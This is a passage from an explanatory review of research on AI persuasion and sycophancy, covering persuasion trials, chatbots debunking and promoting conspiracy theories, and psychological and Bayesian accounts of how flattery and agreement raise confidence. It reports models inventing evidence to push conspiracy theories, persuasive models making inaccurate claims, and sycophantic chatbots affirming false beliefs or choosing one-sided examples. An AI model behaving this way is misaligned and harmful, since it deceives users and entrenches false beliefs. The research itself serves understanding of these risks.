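| A newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.50 points |
| A reward model that picks the most persuasive reply, in open-weight models | 2.32 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 points |
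| Personalization | 0.43 points |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the difference came from the training OpenAI did after the initial stage. Picking replies with a reward model helped much less in commercial models, adding 0.63 points on average, close to the effect of personalization.

The two studies of personalization don't strictly contradict each other. Salvi and his coauthors had only 150 debates for each combination of opponent and information, so their estimate is compatible with a large benefit, a small one or none. Personalization may also have actually helped more in their study, because their instructions limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Knowing the person helps a model choose when it can make only one argument, but matters less when it can make 25, because almost anyone will probably find at least one of them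 appealing.

The "non-personalized" models could still respond to what people typed. If someone said she opposed a new rail line because it would run past her house, the model could bring up noise barriers without having a profile of her. Both groups received this kind of personalization, so the 0.43 points measure only what the extra information added. This responsiveness may explain some of the advantage of a live conversation over a fixed message, but the conversations also contained more material than a 200-word text, and the experiment didn't separate the two effects.

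Personal information may still be harmful even if it makes AI models only slightly more persuasive. In the experiments on memory, stored notes about users changed which side the assistant took. The persuasion experiments fixed the side in advance, so they could only measure whether personal information helped the model argue for it.

### Many claims, some of them false

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and presenting facts and evidence. The factual strategy worked best, while appeals to moral values did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Strategies that led models to make more checkable claims were more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a further shift in opinion of about 0.3 points.

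Hackenburg and colleagues tested this more directly in their 2026 trial against expert humans. The models normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI's advantage over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

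This is good evidence that the advantage came from producing so much text so quickly. It's less clear that the number of claims was the cause, since shorter and slower messages also give people more time to think of objections. If it was, each claim might persuade people a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that suits the listener, or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong.

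The most persuasive models tended to be less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checks. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer version was more persuasive than the older one, but its accuracy was 12.5 percentage points lower.

That doesn't mean people found false claims especially convincing. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, it did not become more persuasive. This was a weak test, since the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all their experiments, models that made more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy is probably a side effect of having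 to produce many claims, because the model runs short of true ones.

People are bad at noticing inaccurate claims. In the 2026 trial, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. Telling a model to be truthful does not entirely solve the problem. In a commentary on the election experiments, quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that models given this instruction can still spread inaccuracies unevenly, because their knowledge is stronger on some subjects than others.

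### AI against and for conspiracy theories

Experiments on conspiracy theories measure confidence in false beliefs more directly than experiments on political opinions do. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo received this text and argued against the theory in a conversation of about eight minutes. Participants rated the theory before and after the conversation, from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). Ratings fell by about 20% and were still lower two months later, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

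*Science*, which published the article, later issued an expression of concern about it. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that Costello and colleagues had found that their analysis did not apply the screening criteria as the article described them, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. They released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers, and the reduction in belief is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

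Costello, Pennycook and Rand expected tailoring to be important because two people may have different evidence for the same theory, and a general rebuttal may not address either person's. Their experiment could not test this, since everyone whose belief the AI challenged got a tailored rebuttal. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing it. The study covered theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025, within days of each event. Some participants talked with an AI that argued against their theory, and others read a fixed list of the known facts. The conversation reduced belief by 5.6 points more than the list did after the first event and 6.5 points more after the second.

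Tailoring may explain only part of that difference, because the AI was also trying to persuade people and the list wasn't written to do that. The result also casts some doubt on the idea that persuasion depends on the number of facts. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI relied less on evidence than it did with older conspiracy theories, and more often advised caution and asked people what would change their minds.

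The type of tailoring doesn't seem to matter much. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed there had been fraud in the 2020 election. One AI tailored its rebuttals to the information behind a participant's claim, and another tailored them to the participant's values. Both reduced confidence in the claim, with no significant difference between them.

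AI can also make people believe conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Fact-checks classified about nine in ten of these theories as false. An AI then argued for or against each participant's theory. One participant was 49% sure that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behavior. GPT-4o agreed and invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. The AI then corrected the false claims in a second conversation, and their confidence fell to 10%.

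Most people moved much less than that, but on average the AI was about as good at promoting theories as at refuting them.

| Model | Average rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Average fall when it argued against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to argue truthfully | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |
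| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points |

The averages don't show that large changes in belief were more often toward the truth. With the unsafeguarded GPT-4o, belief fell by 40 points or more in 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory, but rose that much in only 7% of those who heard arguments for it. GPT-5.2 was an exception to the whole pattern. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it usually argued against it instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

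The instruction to argue truthfully reduced the harm by about two-thirds. In 15% of conversations the model failed to promote the theory, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. When the model did comply, it could still mislead people by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out the context, as in the reply about the open fridge. In the two experiments without this instruction, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations raised belief by about 11 points.

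Corrections worked well when they came immediately. After the second, corrective conversation, people who had heard arguments for a theory believed it slightly less than they had at the start, by 5.8 points with the unsafeguarded GPT-4o and 3.2 points with the standard one. The experiments don't show what happens if the correction comes weeks later or never comes.

### Strengthening a belief that someone already holds

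Nearly all of these chatbots were meant to change people's minds, so the size of their effect is a poor guide to how much affirmation strengthens a view the user already has.

One reason is that people who already agree can't move much further up the rating scale. Someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can rise by 10 points at most. In the 2025 experiments on political issues, the average shift was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 among people who initially disagreed with the model's position. But these ratings measured agreement, so they wouldn't show any rise in certainty.

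Unlike an ordinary assistant, the models were also instructed to defend a position, and they did so with dozens of claims. An assistant that affirms its user may offer only a compliment and a "yes". This could have less effect, because it gives the user no new evidence. But it could also need less evidence to work, since people have little reason to look for flaws in a reply that agrees with them. A flattering tone and people's trust in the assistant as a source may matter more when an assistant affirms its user than in a political argument.

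The experiments in which AI promoted conspiracy theories come closest to affirmation. Participants named a theory they found partly credible, with an average belief of about 55, and the AI told some of them it was true. With both versions of GPT-4o that had no instruction to be truthful, people who heard arguments for their theory rated the arguments as stronger, and the AI as less adversarial, than people who heard arguments against it. Costello and colleagues suggest this was because the AI affirmed participants' judgment instead of challenging it. But they chose undecided participants, and leave the question of whether AI can entrench committed believers to future research.

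People can also persuade themselves of a view by arguing for it, even when the other side never agrees. In the debates with GPT-4, Salvi and colleagues found that participants tended to move toward the side they had to argue for, even though their opponents argued against it, except in debates against personalized GPT-4. A user who explains her theory to a validating chatbot is also arguing for it, so she might become more confident in it even without the chatbot's validation.

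## Why do flattery and a trusted source make people surer of what they already think?

Compliments and agreement can affect how people feel about a belief they already hold, even though neither gives them new evidence. Compliments mostly make people like whoever gives them. Agreement does more to make people feel correct, especially when it comes from someone who seems to know the subject and has no reason to please them. But praise for something unrelated to a belief can make people less defensive about it, and agreement that goes too far can make them back away from it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments without AI, many of them small, and some of the effects have replicated poorly.

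### Flattery and liking

In 1964, the psychologist Edward Jones wrote the classic account of ingratiation, which means trying to get someone to like you in order to get something from them. *Ingratiation as a political tactic* lists four common tactics: praising the other person, agreeing with their opinions, doing them favors and presenting oneself well. Sycophantic assistants use at least praise and agreement.

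Jones saw that flatterers face a dilemma, because the more they need someone's favor, the more reason that person has to doubt their compliments. If an employee praises the boss's plan the day before a pay review, the boss can easily guess that the employee wants a raise.

Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, pooled experiments on ingratiation tactics such as flattery. Ingratiation slightly improved people's ratings of the ingratiator's performance and had a significantly larger effect on how much they liked the ingratiator. The effects varied with the tactic and with how transparent it was. Both outcomes are opinions about the ingratiator, so they don't show whether flattery makes people surer of what they already think.

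Seeing through flattery doesn't fully protect people from it. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested this in 2010 with an advertisement in which a department store complimented readers on their sense of style. Readers discounted the compliment when they thought about its obvious motive, but their immediate, automatic reaction to the store was still favorable. Their university, HKUST (2010), quotes the researchers' explanation that "humans have a basic desire to believe in good things about themselves". According to the summary in Neuroscience Marketing's *Flattery Will Get You Somewhere*, the automatic reaction had more effect after a delay than the considered one and held up better against criticism of the store.

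People respond to flattery from computers too. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task. Some got praise that they thought reflected their work, some got praise that they knew was unrelated to it, and the rest got neutral comments. Compared with the neutral group, people who knew the praise was unrelated to their work still felt better, liked the computer more and rated their own performance higher. That higher rating is the result closest to a change in confidence.

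The experiment had only about 14 people in each group, though, so a difference had to be at least about 1.1 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Small experiments that do find an effect tend to overestimate it.

Lee (2008) later tested flattery in a trivia game in which participants knew the computer's answers might be wrong. Flattery improved their impressions of the computer, but only among women and when a cartoon character accompanied the text. It also made participants more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less likely to follow its suggestions. So people can like a flattering computer more but trust its answers less, which would limit how much its praise strengthens their beliefs.

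### Expertise, trustworthiness and having nothing to gain

Psychologists usually divide a source's credibility into expertise, meaning how likely the source is to know the truth, and trustworthiness, meaning how likely it is to tell the truth. In a well-known early experiment, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students the same articles but attributed them to different sources. For example, they told some students that an article about whether atomic submarines were feasible was by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and told others that it was from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Students moved toward an article's conclusion more often when they trusted its source. Four weeks later this difference had disappeared, probably because students still remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source.

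Pornpitakpan reviewed five decades of research on source credibility in 2004 and concluded that more credible sources are usually more persuasive, with many exceptions. In some experiments, for example, a less credible advocate did more to strengthen the support of people who already favored the position, apparently because they thought of additional arguments to make up for the weak advocate. Most of this research tested messages meant to change people's minds, so it is less informative about sources that agree with them.

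But the reason for trusting a disinterested source also applies when that source agrees with us. Suppose the woman who thinks an open fridge will cool her kitchen mentions the idea to a dinner guest and to a repairer working next door, and both say it will work. The guest may just be polite, so his agreement is weak evidence that she's right. The repairer gains nothing by agreeing, so she will probably assume he agrees because the idea is sound. He could still be wrong, but she has no obvious reason to discount what he says.

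A 1966 experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams shows how much people care about a speaker's motives. A convicted criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was very persuasive when he argued for tougher courts, against his own interest, even though his expertise was the same in both cases.

An assistant may look more like the repairer than the guest, because it earns no commission from the user's decision and doesn't need her friendship. But developers train assistants partly on human ratings, so an assistant's "yes" may be shaped as much by what pleases people as the guest's is. Users who see a chatbot as objective have little reason to suspect this.

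### Feeling clear and feeling correct

*Unpacking Attitude Certainty* (Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker, 2007) gave the main evidence that clarity and correctness are separate parts of certainty. People's questionnaire answers about the two formed separate clusters. Repeating an opinion made people feel clearer about it, while learning that most others shared it made them feel more correct. Each feeling independently made people more resistant to opposing arguments.

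A stronger sense of correctness may also affect how people treat those who disagree. In *When i'm right you're wrong*, Niedbala, Hohman and Elleby (2018) linked this sense to anger at opponents and a greater wish to confront them.

Repeating an opinion can make it more extreme as well as clearer. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, varied how often each group member talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it. People who stated their own view more often moved further from neutral. This effect was in addition to any influence from other people's arguments, which had been the usual explanation for why discussion makes groups more extreme.

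A user who spends ten minutes explaining her opinion may therefore become clearer about it and more extreme, whatever the chatbot says. This is another reason to compare a validating chatbot with a neutral one that discusses the same subject.

### Hearing that someone else agrees

*Social Corroboration and Opinion Extremity* (Baron et al., 1996) provides the most direct evidence that agreement raises confidence. It reports four experiments on what happens when people learn that others share their opinion.

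| Experiment | What people judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | College women rated how attractive other people were | Ratings became more extreme after agreement and less extreme after contradiction |
| 2 | Dental patients rated the comfort of the dentist's chair | Ratings became more extreme after agreement from either fellow patients or the dentist |
| 3 | Participants decided whether and how much to give to a charity | People were more confident and gave more after agreement |
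| 4 | The same task as in experiment 1, with short or long viewing times | Ratings were most extreme after agreement, and confidence changed more when viewing had been brief |

Baron and colleagues concluded that agreement makes people more confident and that this confidence then makes their opinions more extreme. Their statistical analysis of the fourth experiment fits that order but can't prove it, because they varied agreement directly and only measured confidence.

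The result for viewing times is the most useful for understanding false beliefs. People who have had only a brief look at something have little evidence of their own, so someone else's opinion counts for more. By the same reasoning, the woman with the fridge should gain more confidence from a "yes" if she has never tried her idea than if she has tried it several times and watched the thermometer. However, the confidence result in the fourth experiment combines the effects of agreement and contradiction, so it doesn't show how much agreement alone raised confidence.

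The experiments also used matters of taste, such as whether a dentist's chair feels comfortable. People can't be factually wrong about these, so the participants' extra confidence wasn't a mistake in the way that extra confidence in the fridge plan would be.

An assistant that restates a user's view in every reply could make the view seem more popular than it is, if repetition affects people the same way when it comes from a chatbot as when it comes from a person. Weaver and colleagues (2007) found that when one person in a group repeats an opinion, listeners come to think that more of the group shares it. This seems to happen because a repeated opinion comes to mind more easily, not because listeners consciously infer anything from the repetition. Users may also assume that an assistant's answer reflects what many people have written, which would make its agreement feel like agreement from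 many people.

Affirming replies usually contain more than a bare "yes", and the extra material could also raise confidence. Koriat and colleagues (2018) cite earlier findings that additional information can increase people's confidence in their judgments without improving accuracy. Questioning witnesses after an event has a similar effect on their confidence in what they saw. An assistant that lists supporting reasons gives the user additional information, and one that asks interested follow-up questions prompts her to retell her story.

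### Confidence in one's own reasons

According to Richard Petty and Pablo Briñol's self-validation account, people may have many thoughts in favor of an idea but give those thoughts little weight if they doubt them. Anything that makes people surer of their thoughts, including a compliment or even a gesture, increases the influence of those thoughts on their opinion.

Briñol and Petty tested this in 2003 by having students nod or shake their heads while listening to a recorded message, supposedly to test a pair of headphones. Nodding made students more persuaded when the message had strong arguments and less persuaded when it had weak ones. The result for weak arguments is hard to explain if nodding simply made people agreeable. According to self-validation, the weak arguments caused critical thoughts, and nodding made students more confident in those thoughts.

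The same process may explain the result of Blankenship and colleagues' drug-testing experiment, because being told they had beaten a strong opponent could have made students trust their own thoughts more. Researchers have found validation effects in many experiments, but Petty, Briñol and their collaborators did a large share of that work.

If the account is right, the effect of praise depends on what the person was thinking just before it. Suppose the woman with the fridge has just given three reasons why her plan will work, and the assistant replies, "You've thought about this carefully." The compliment should make her more confident in those reasons, although the assistant hasn't endorsed any of them. If she had been wondering where the fridge's heat goes, the same compliment should strengthen her doubt.

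### Praise that makes people more open to evidence

Claude Steele's self-affirmation theory gives one reason praise might sometimes weaken a false belief. Steele proposed in 1988 that people want to see themselves as good and capable overall, and that they can make up for a threat to one part of that image by thinking about another. For someone whose political identity includes support for the death penalty, evidence against it is a threat. If she has just been thinking about what a good friend she is, she has less need to reject the evidence. "Self-affirmation" here means strengthening people's sense of their own worth, not telling them that their beliefs are right.

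*When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (Cohen, Aronson and Steele, 2000) reports three experiments with students who had strong political views. In the second, which is the most relevant to flattery, 80 supporters and opponents of the death penalty took a test of how well they could read people in photographs. The experimenter told a randomly chosen half that they had done extraordinarily well, with 22 of 25 answers correct and a score in the top 5%. The other half got no feedback. All the students then read an invented scientific report that contradicted their view.

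On a 7-point scale, the praised students moved 1.93 points toward the report on average, compared with 1.25 points for the others. About 62% of the praised students moved at least two points, as did 40% of the rest. Even though the praise was false and came from a stranger, it made students less attached to their existing opinion. The difference only just reached statistical significance.

In the third experiment, 64 students with strong views on abortion read a debate with good arguments on both sides. Half then wrote about a personal value important to them, and the others wrote about one that mattered little to them. Students rated how the debate had affected their confidence in their own view, from 1 (much less confident) through 5 (no change) to 9 (much more confident). Those who wrote about a less important value averaged 6.35, so reading both sides had made them surer of what they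 already thought. Those who wrote about an important value averaged 5.53, so writing about it reduced the rise in confidence by about 60%.

The first experiment had a weaker result. Students who wrote about a trait they valued responded more favorably overall to a report against their view on the death penalty, but their attitudes toward the death penalty changed about as much as other students' did (1.74 points versus 1.56 on a 13-point scale).

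Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that older research on self-esteem suggested the opposite. People with high self-esteem tend to be harder to persuade, so one might expect raising it to make them more confident and resistant. They give two reasons for the difference. Their praise and writing exercises were unrelated to the belief, so they reminded people that their self-worth didn't depend on it. The students they studied also faced strong evidence against something they cared about, while earlier studies often used weak messages about unimportant subjects.

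Both conditions are often missing when an assistant flatters someone. "You clearly have a practical mind" isn't separate from the fridge plan, because the plan is the assistant's evidence for the compliment. Giving up the plan might mean giving up the compliment too. If the assistant then agrees with the plan, the user sees no contrary evidence to be open to. According to *The route to improve the effectiveness of negative PSAs*, self-affirmation also doesn't reduce a threat if the threatened subject is unimportant to the person, or if they value the affirmed quality less than the threatened one.

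In health studies, self-affirmation has small but positive effects on average. Epton and colleagues (2015) pooled 144 experimental tests in *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* and found effects of 0.17 standard deviations on acceptance of a health message, 0.14 on intentions and 0.32 on behavior.

The results for politics are worse. Several independent research teams used different self-affirmation exercises and consistently found little effect on political attitudes, factual beliefs, conspiracy beliefs or hostility toward the other party. The weak results for factual and conspiracy beliefs are a serious problem for applying the theory to false beliefs.

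*Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate* reports a more encouraging result from an experiment in which people at an English university and nearby residents discussed tuition fees face to face. Participants who had done a self-affirmation task argued with more intellectual humility, according to coders who didn't know who had done the task. So the exercise may change how people discuss a subject more reliably than what they believe about it.

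### Agreement that goes too far

Agreeing with an exaggerated version of someone's strong opinion can make them moderate it. Swann, Pelham and Chidester tested this in 1988 by asking American students with conservative views about women leading questions that assumed even more conservative views. Students who were very certain of their opinions objected to the questions and became more moderate.

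Boaz Hameiri and others later developed this into a method called paradoxical thinking and used it mainly with Israeli Jews. *The paradoxical brain* gives the example of asking people why they think it is an absolute and unquestionable fact that Israel's army is the most moral in the world. Even someone who thinks highly of the army may find this claim too extreme. The discomfort of sharing a view with such an extreme speaker can then lead them to reconsider.

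In *Paradoxical thinking as a new avenue of intervention to promote peace* (Hameiri, Porat and colleagues, 2014), participants saw a long campaign of exaggerated messages that fitted common Israeli views of the conflict with the Palestinians. They became more conciliatory, especially those on the right or in the center. They were also more likely to report that they had voted in the 2013 election for parties that favored a peaceful settlement, and their attitudes were still more conciliatory a year later.

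*Moderating attitudes in times of violence through paradoxical thinking intervention* describes a second field study, which ran for six weeks in a small, mostly right-wing and religious city. The researchers compared 215 residents with 320 similar people from elsewhere. The residents with the most hawkish views became more moderate. But because the study compared different places, other local events could have contributed to the change.

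The right amount of exaggeration is hard to find. Hameiri, Idan and colleagues (2020), in *The Paradoxical Thinking 'Sweet Spot'*, showed each of 201 Israeli Jews one of four editorials against free health care for asylum seekers, ranging from fairly moderate to openly racist. All the participants had already disagreed with an editorial in favor of free care. After reading, they rated from 0 to 100 how much the editorial had made them reconsider their views.

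Among people whose opinion was tied to strong moral convictions, the second most extreme version scored 6.7 points higher than the mildest. It also scored 6.3 points higher than the most extreme version, but that difference was not quite significant. Participants seemed to reject the most extreme version outright. Among people with weaker moral convictions, the four versions did not differ significantly. The average rating across the whole sample was only 8.8 out of 100, so most people said they had reconsidered very little.

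Other researchers have found similar effects, but the level of exaggeration that worked has varied. The German psychologists Knab and Steffens moderated anti-refugee attitudes with exaggerated questions in 2019. *The psychology of paradoxical thinking* (Dolan, 2026) describes three experiments, reported by Yaffe, Kochav and Lifshin in 2026, that used exaggerated arguments in favor of prostitution. In the first, with 231 people from several countries, only the milder argument lowered support for prostitution. In the second, with 103 Israelis, the more extreme argument worked better. Lifshin was surprised by how many people accepted the milder argument, and warned that a badly judged message may strengthen the attitude it was meant to weaken.

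That warning matters for assistants because most of their affirming replies are probably closer to the mild editorial than to the extreme ones. Extravagant praise for the fridge plan might make the woman suspicious, but "Yes, that will work" would not.

Self-affirmation is supposed to reduce the threat to a person's identity, while *Attitudes in an interpersonal context* describes increased threat as an important reason people retreat from exaggerated agreement. A reply that combined warm praise with extravagant agreement might therefore weaken both effects, because the praise could make an extreme claim less disturbing and the agreement would leave the user with no contrary evidence to consider.

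### What these theories predict for chatbots

The theories make different predictions for a chatbot that praises the person and one that endorses her claim.

| Theory or effect | If the chatbot praises the person | If the chatbot endorses the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ingratiation | She likes it more, with little direct effect on the belief | She likes it more, but may discount the agreement if she sees it as flattery |
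| Source credibility | She trusts it less if the praise seems insincere | She becomes surer if it seems expert and disinterested |
| Clarity and correctness | She feels little more correct unless she takes the praise as agreement | She feels more correct |
| Social corroboration | Little effect | Her confidence rises, most of all if she has little evidence of her own |
| Self-validation | Whatever she is thinking gains weight, including doubts | The reasons she has just given gain weight |
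| Self-affirmation | She is more open to contrary evidence, if the praise is about something else and the evidence follows | No gain in openness |
| Exaggerated agreement | No clear prediction | She retreats if it goes well beyond her view and she is strongly committed |

By most predictions, endorsement should make people surer of what they already think, unless they suspect a motive or find the agreement absurd. Consistent with this, experiments by Cheng and colleagues found that affirming replies made people feel more in the right, both in imagined quarrels and in live chats about their own conflicts.

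The predictions about praise conflict, and its effect probably depends on what is praised and what comes next. Praising the reasoning behind a belief should usually strengthen the belief. Praising an unrelated quality before a clear correction might make the correction easier to accept, though the failed replications in politics suggest that this effect will be small at best.

An experiment could test the difference directly by praising some users for their reasoning, others for their kindness to friends, and the rest not at all. Half of each group would then receive agreement and the other half a correction. If self-affirmation works as Steele proposed, users praised for their kindness should lose the most confidence after the correction. If praise mainly validates whatever people have just been thinking, users praised for their reasoning should lose the least.

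## How can agreement mislead even a careful reasoner?

Even people who reason carefully can become more confident in a false belief if they underestimate how often a sycophantic assistant agrees with false ideas. Their logic may be sound, but they treat each "yes" as stronger evidence than it is. An assistant that gives only true facts can have the same effect if it picks the facts to suit the user.

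### How much a "yes" is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of it if the belief is false)

The ratio in parentheses is called the likelihood ratio. If the evidence is equally likely whether the belief is true or false, the ratio is 1 and confidence in the belief shouldn't change.

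In an invented example, the woman with the fridge gives her plan a 30% chance of working, or odds of 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. She thinks the assistant says "you're right" to 90% of people with true ideas and 20% of people with false ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so one "you're right" raises her odds to 1.93, a probability of about 66%. If she asks three times and treats the replies as independent, she multiplies her original odds by 4.5 three times and reaches a probability of about 97.5%.

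She may be wrong to treat the replies as independent. If the assistant repeats itself because its first "yes" is still in the conversation, the second and third give her no new evidence, and her confidence should stay at 66%.

She may also be wrong about the rates. Suppose the assistant actually agrees with 95% of true ideas and 80% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.19, and one "yes" justifies about 34% confidence.

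| What she hears | Her belief if she assumes rates of 90% and 20% | The belief that the true rates (95% and 80%) justify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 30% | 30% |
| One "yes" | 66% | 34% |
| Three independent "yes" replies | 97.5% | 42% |
| One "no" | 5% | 10% |

If many users made the same assumption about ideas like hers, those who felt 66% sure after one "yes" would be right only 34% of the time. This overconfidence of 32 percentage points would come entirely from a wrong belief about the assistant. Under the true rates, a "no" should lower her belief by 20 points, while a "yes" should raise it by only 4. But she would hear "no" in only about 16% of such conversations.

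A user who knows how often an assistant flatters can correct for it. In a model by Conlon and Schwardmann, users discount the flattery they expect, so an assistant pushes them toward their own view only if it is more sycophantic than they expected.

### Why people may trust an agreeable source too much

A careful reasoner can reasonably treat agreement as evidence that a source is accurate. Suppose someone is 80% sure of an answer, and she is right 80% of the time when she is that sure. A source that is always right has an 80% chance of agreeing with her, while one that guesses randomly between two possible answers has a 50% chance. Agreement is therefore 1.6 times as likely from the accurate source. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) attributes this argument to the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro. It also cites later work by Gentzkow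 and others on people who judge a source by whether it agrees with their own reasoning. If that reasoning is even slightly biased, these people come to trust like-minded sources too much.

Users could find out how often an assistant endorses false ideas by checking its answers, but they may check mainly the answers that surprise them. The woman with the fridge might look up the physics if the assistant told her the plan would fail, but open the door without checking if it told her the plan would work. She would catch few of its mistaken endorsements, and could keep her estimate of 20% for a long time.

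Cheng and Reshidi show that users' habit of checking surprising answers more often than expected ones can also give companies a reason to make assistants sycophantic, even if users don't reward agreement. In their model, a company wants its assistant to look as reliable on every subject as it is on the ones it advertises. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often, the company does best by moving at least some answers toward what users already believe. If users check all answers at the same rate, it does best by exaggerating, moving answers away from what they expected.

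### Examples that fit the user's own guess

Users may find one-sided examples harder to discount than a bare "yes", because each example can be true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyzes what happens when a chatbot chooses examples to match the user's current guess.

The reasoner starts with some data, d₀, and gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). She picks one hypothesis, h*, at random according to those probabilities and tells it to the chatbot. An impartial chatbot ignores h* and draws its next example from the real world. After many examples, she settles on the truth, or on whichever of her hypotheses best predicts what she has seen.

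A sycophantic chatbot instead draws the example d₁ from p(d | h*), the examples that would turn up if her guess were right. She doesn't know this, so she updates on d₁ as if it came from the world. Batista and Griffiths then average her new belief over all the guesses she might voice and all the examples she might get:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = Σ [p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / p(d₁ | d₀)] × p(d₁ | d₀) = p(h | d₀)

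The sum runs over the possible examples. The part in square brackets is Bayes' rule, and the factor after it is how often the chatbot produces each example. The two copies of p(d₁ | d₀) cancel because the chatbot produces examples exactly as often as the user's own beliefs predict. The average belief therefore stays where it started, regardless of what is true.

Individuals' confidence can change a lot even when the group's average doesn't. Imagine 100 people who are each 70% sure that an open fridge cools a kitchen. Seventy of them tell the chatbot that it does, and 30 tell it the opposite. The chatbot gives each person a report from someone's kitchen, drawn at random as if that person's stated view were true. Suppose that 80% of reports would describe a cooler kitchen if the plan worked, and 20% would if it didn't. On average, 62 people will hear about a cooler kitchen and become 90% sure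 that the plan works, while 38 will hear about a warmer one and drop to 37%, which leaves the group's average at 70%.

If the conversations continue, about 70 people will become almost certain that the plan works and 30 almost certain that it doesn't. The 70 are wrong, because an open fridge warms the kitchen, but the chatbot would have produced the same split if they had been right.

The average stays fixed only if people voice each view with a probability equal to their confidence in it. If all 100 people had voiced the view they thought more likely, the average would have risen from 70% to about 80% after one report. A group that mostly believes something false could then move further from the truth, so the derivation may understate the harm.

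The reasoner in this account makes only one mistake, which is to assume that the examples she sees are drawn from the world rather than chosen to fit her question. She isn't trying to prove herself right or looking for flattering evidence. Batista and Griffiths note that search engines already create a weaker version of this problem, because people who search for the health risks of caffeine get pages about risks. A chatbot isn't limited to existing pages and can write new material to fit the question.

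### The number game

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction with a version of a task the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason showed people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to discover the underlying rule by proposing other sets of three. People who suspected "even numbers going up by two" typically proposed sets like 8-10-12, learned that these fitted the rule, and took this as confirmation. The actual rule was just "increasing numbers", so they could never discover their mistake with such tests.

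In the new version, the AI model GPT-5.1 supplied the examples, and the rule was that all three numbers must be even. The 557 participants, recruited online, first saw 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct, and then saw another example. A guess counted as correct only if its sole requirement was that the numbers be even. Batista and Griffiths randomly assigned each person to one of five chatbots.

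| Chatbot | How it chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirming | They fitted both the person's guess and the true rule | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Disconfirming | They broke the person's guess but fitted the true rule | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Random | They came from a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Default | It had no instructions about choosing them | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
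| Agreeable | It had no instructions about choosing them, but validated the person enthusiastically | 11.8% | Between −56.8 and +9.5 points |

Batista and Griffiths plot the agreeable chatbot's effect on confidence without giving the number. But they report that the groups' average changes in confidence ranged from −56.8 to +9.5, so enthusiastic validation raised confidence by at most 9.5 points, if at all. People also discovered the rule slightly more often with this chatbot than with the confirming one. This suggests that the choice of examples matters more than the enthusiasm. Similarly, in an experiment by Rathje and colleagues on political topics, one-sided facts were the main reason people became more certain, according to Hedrih's PsyPost article.

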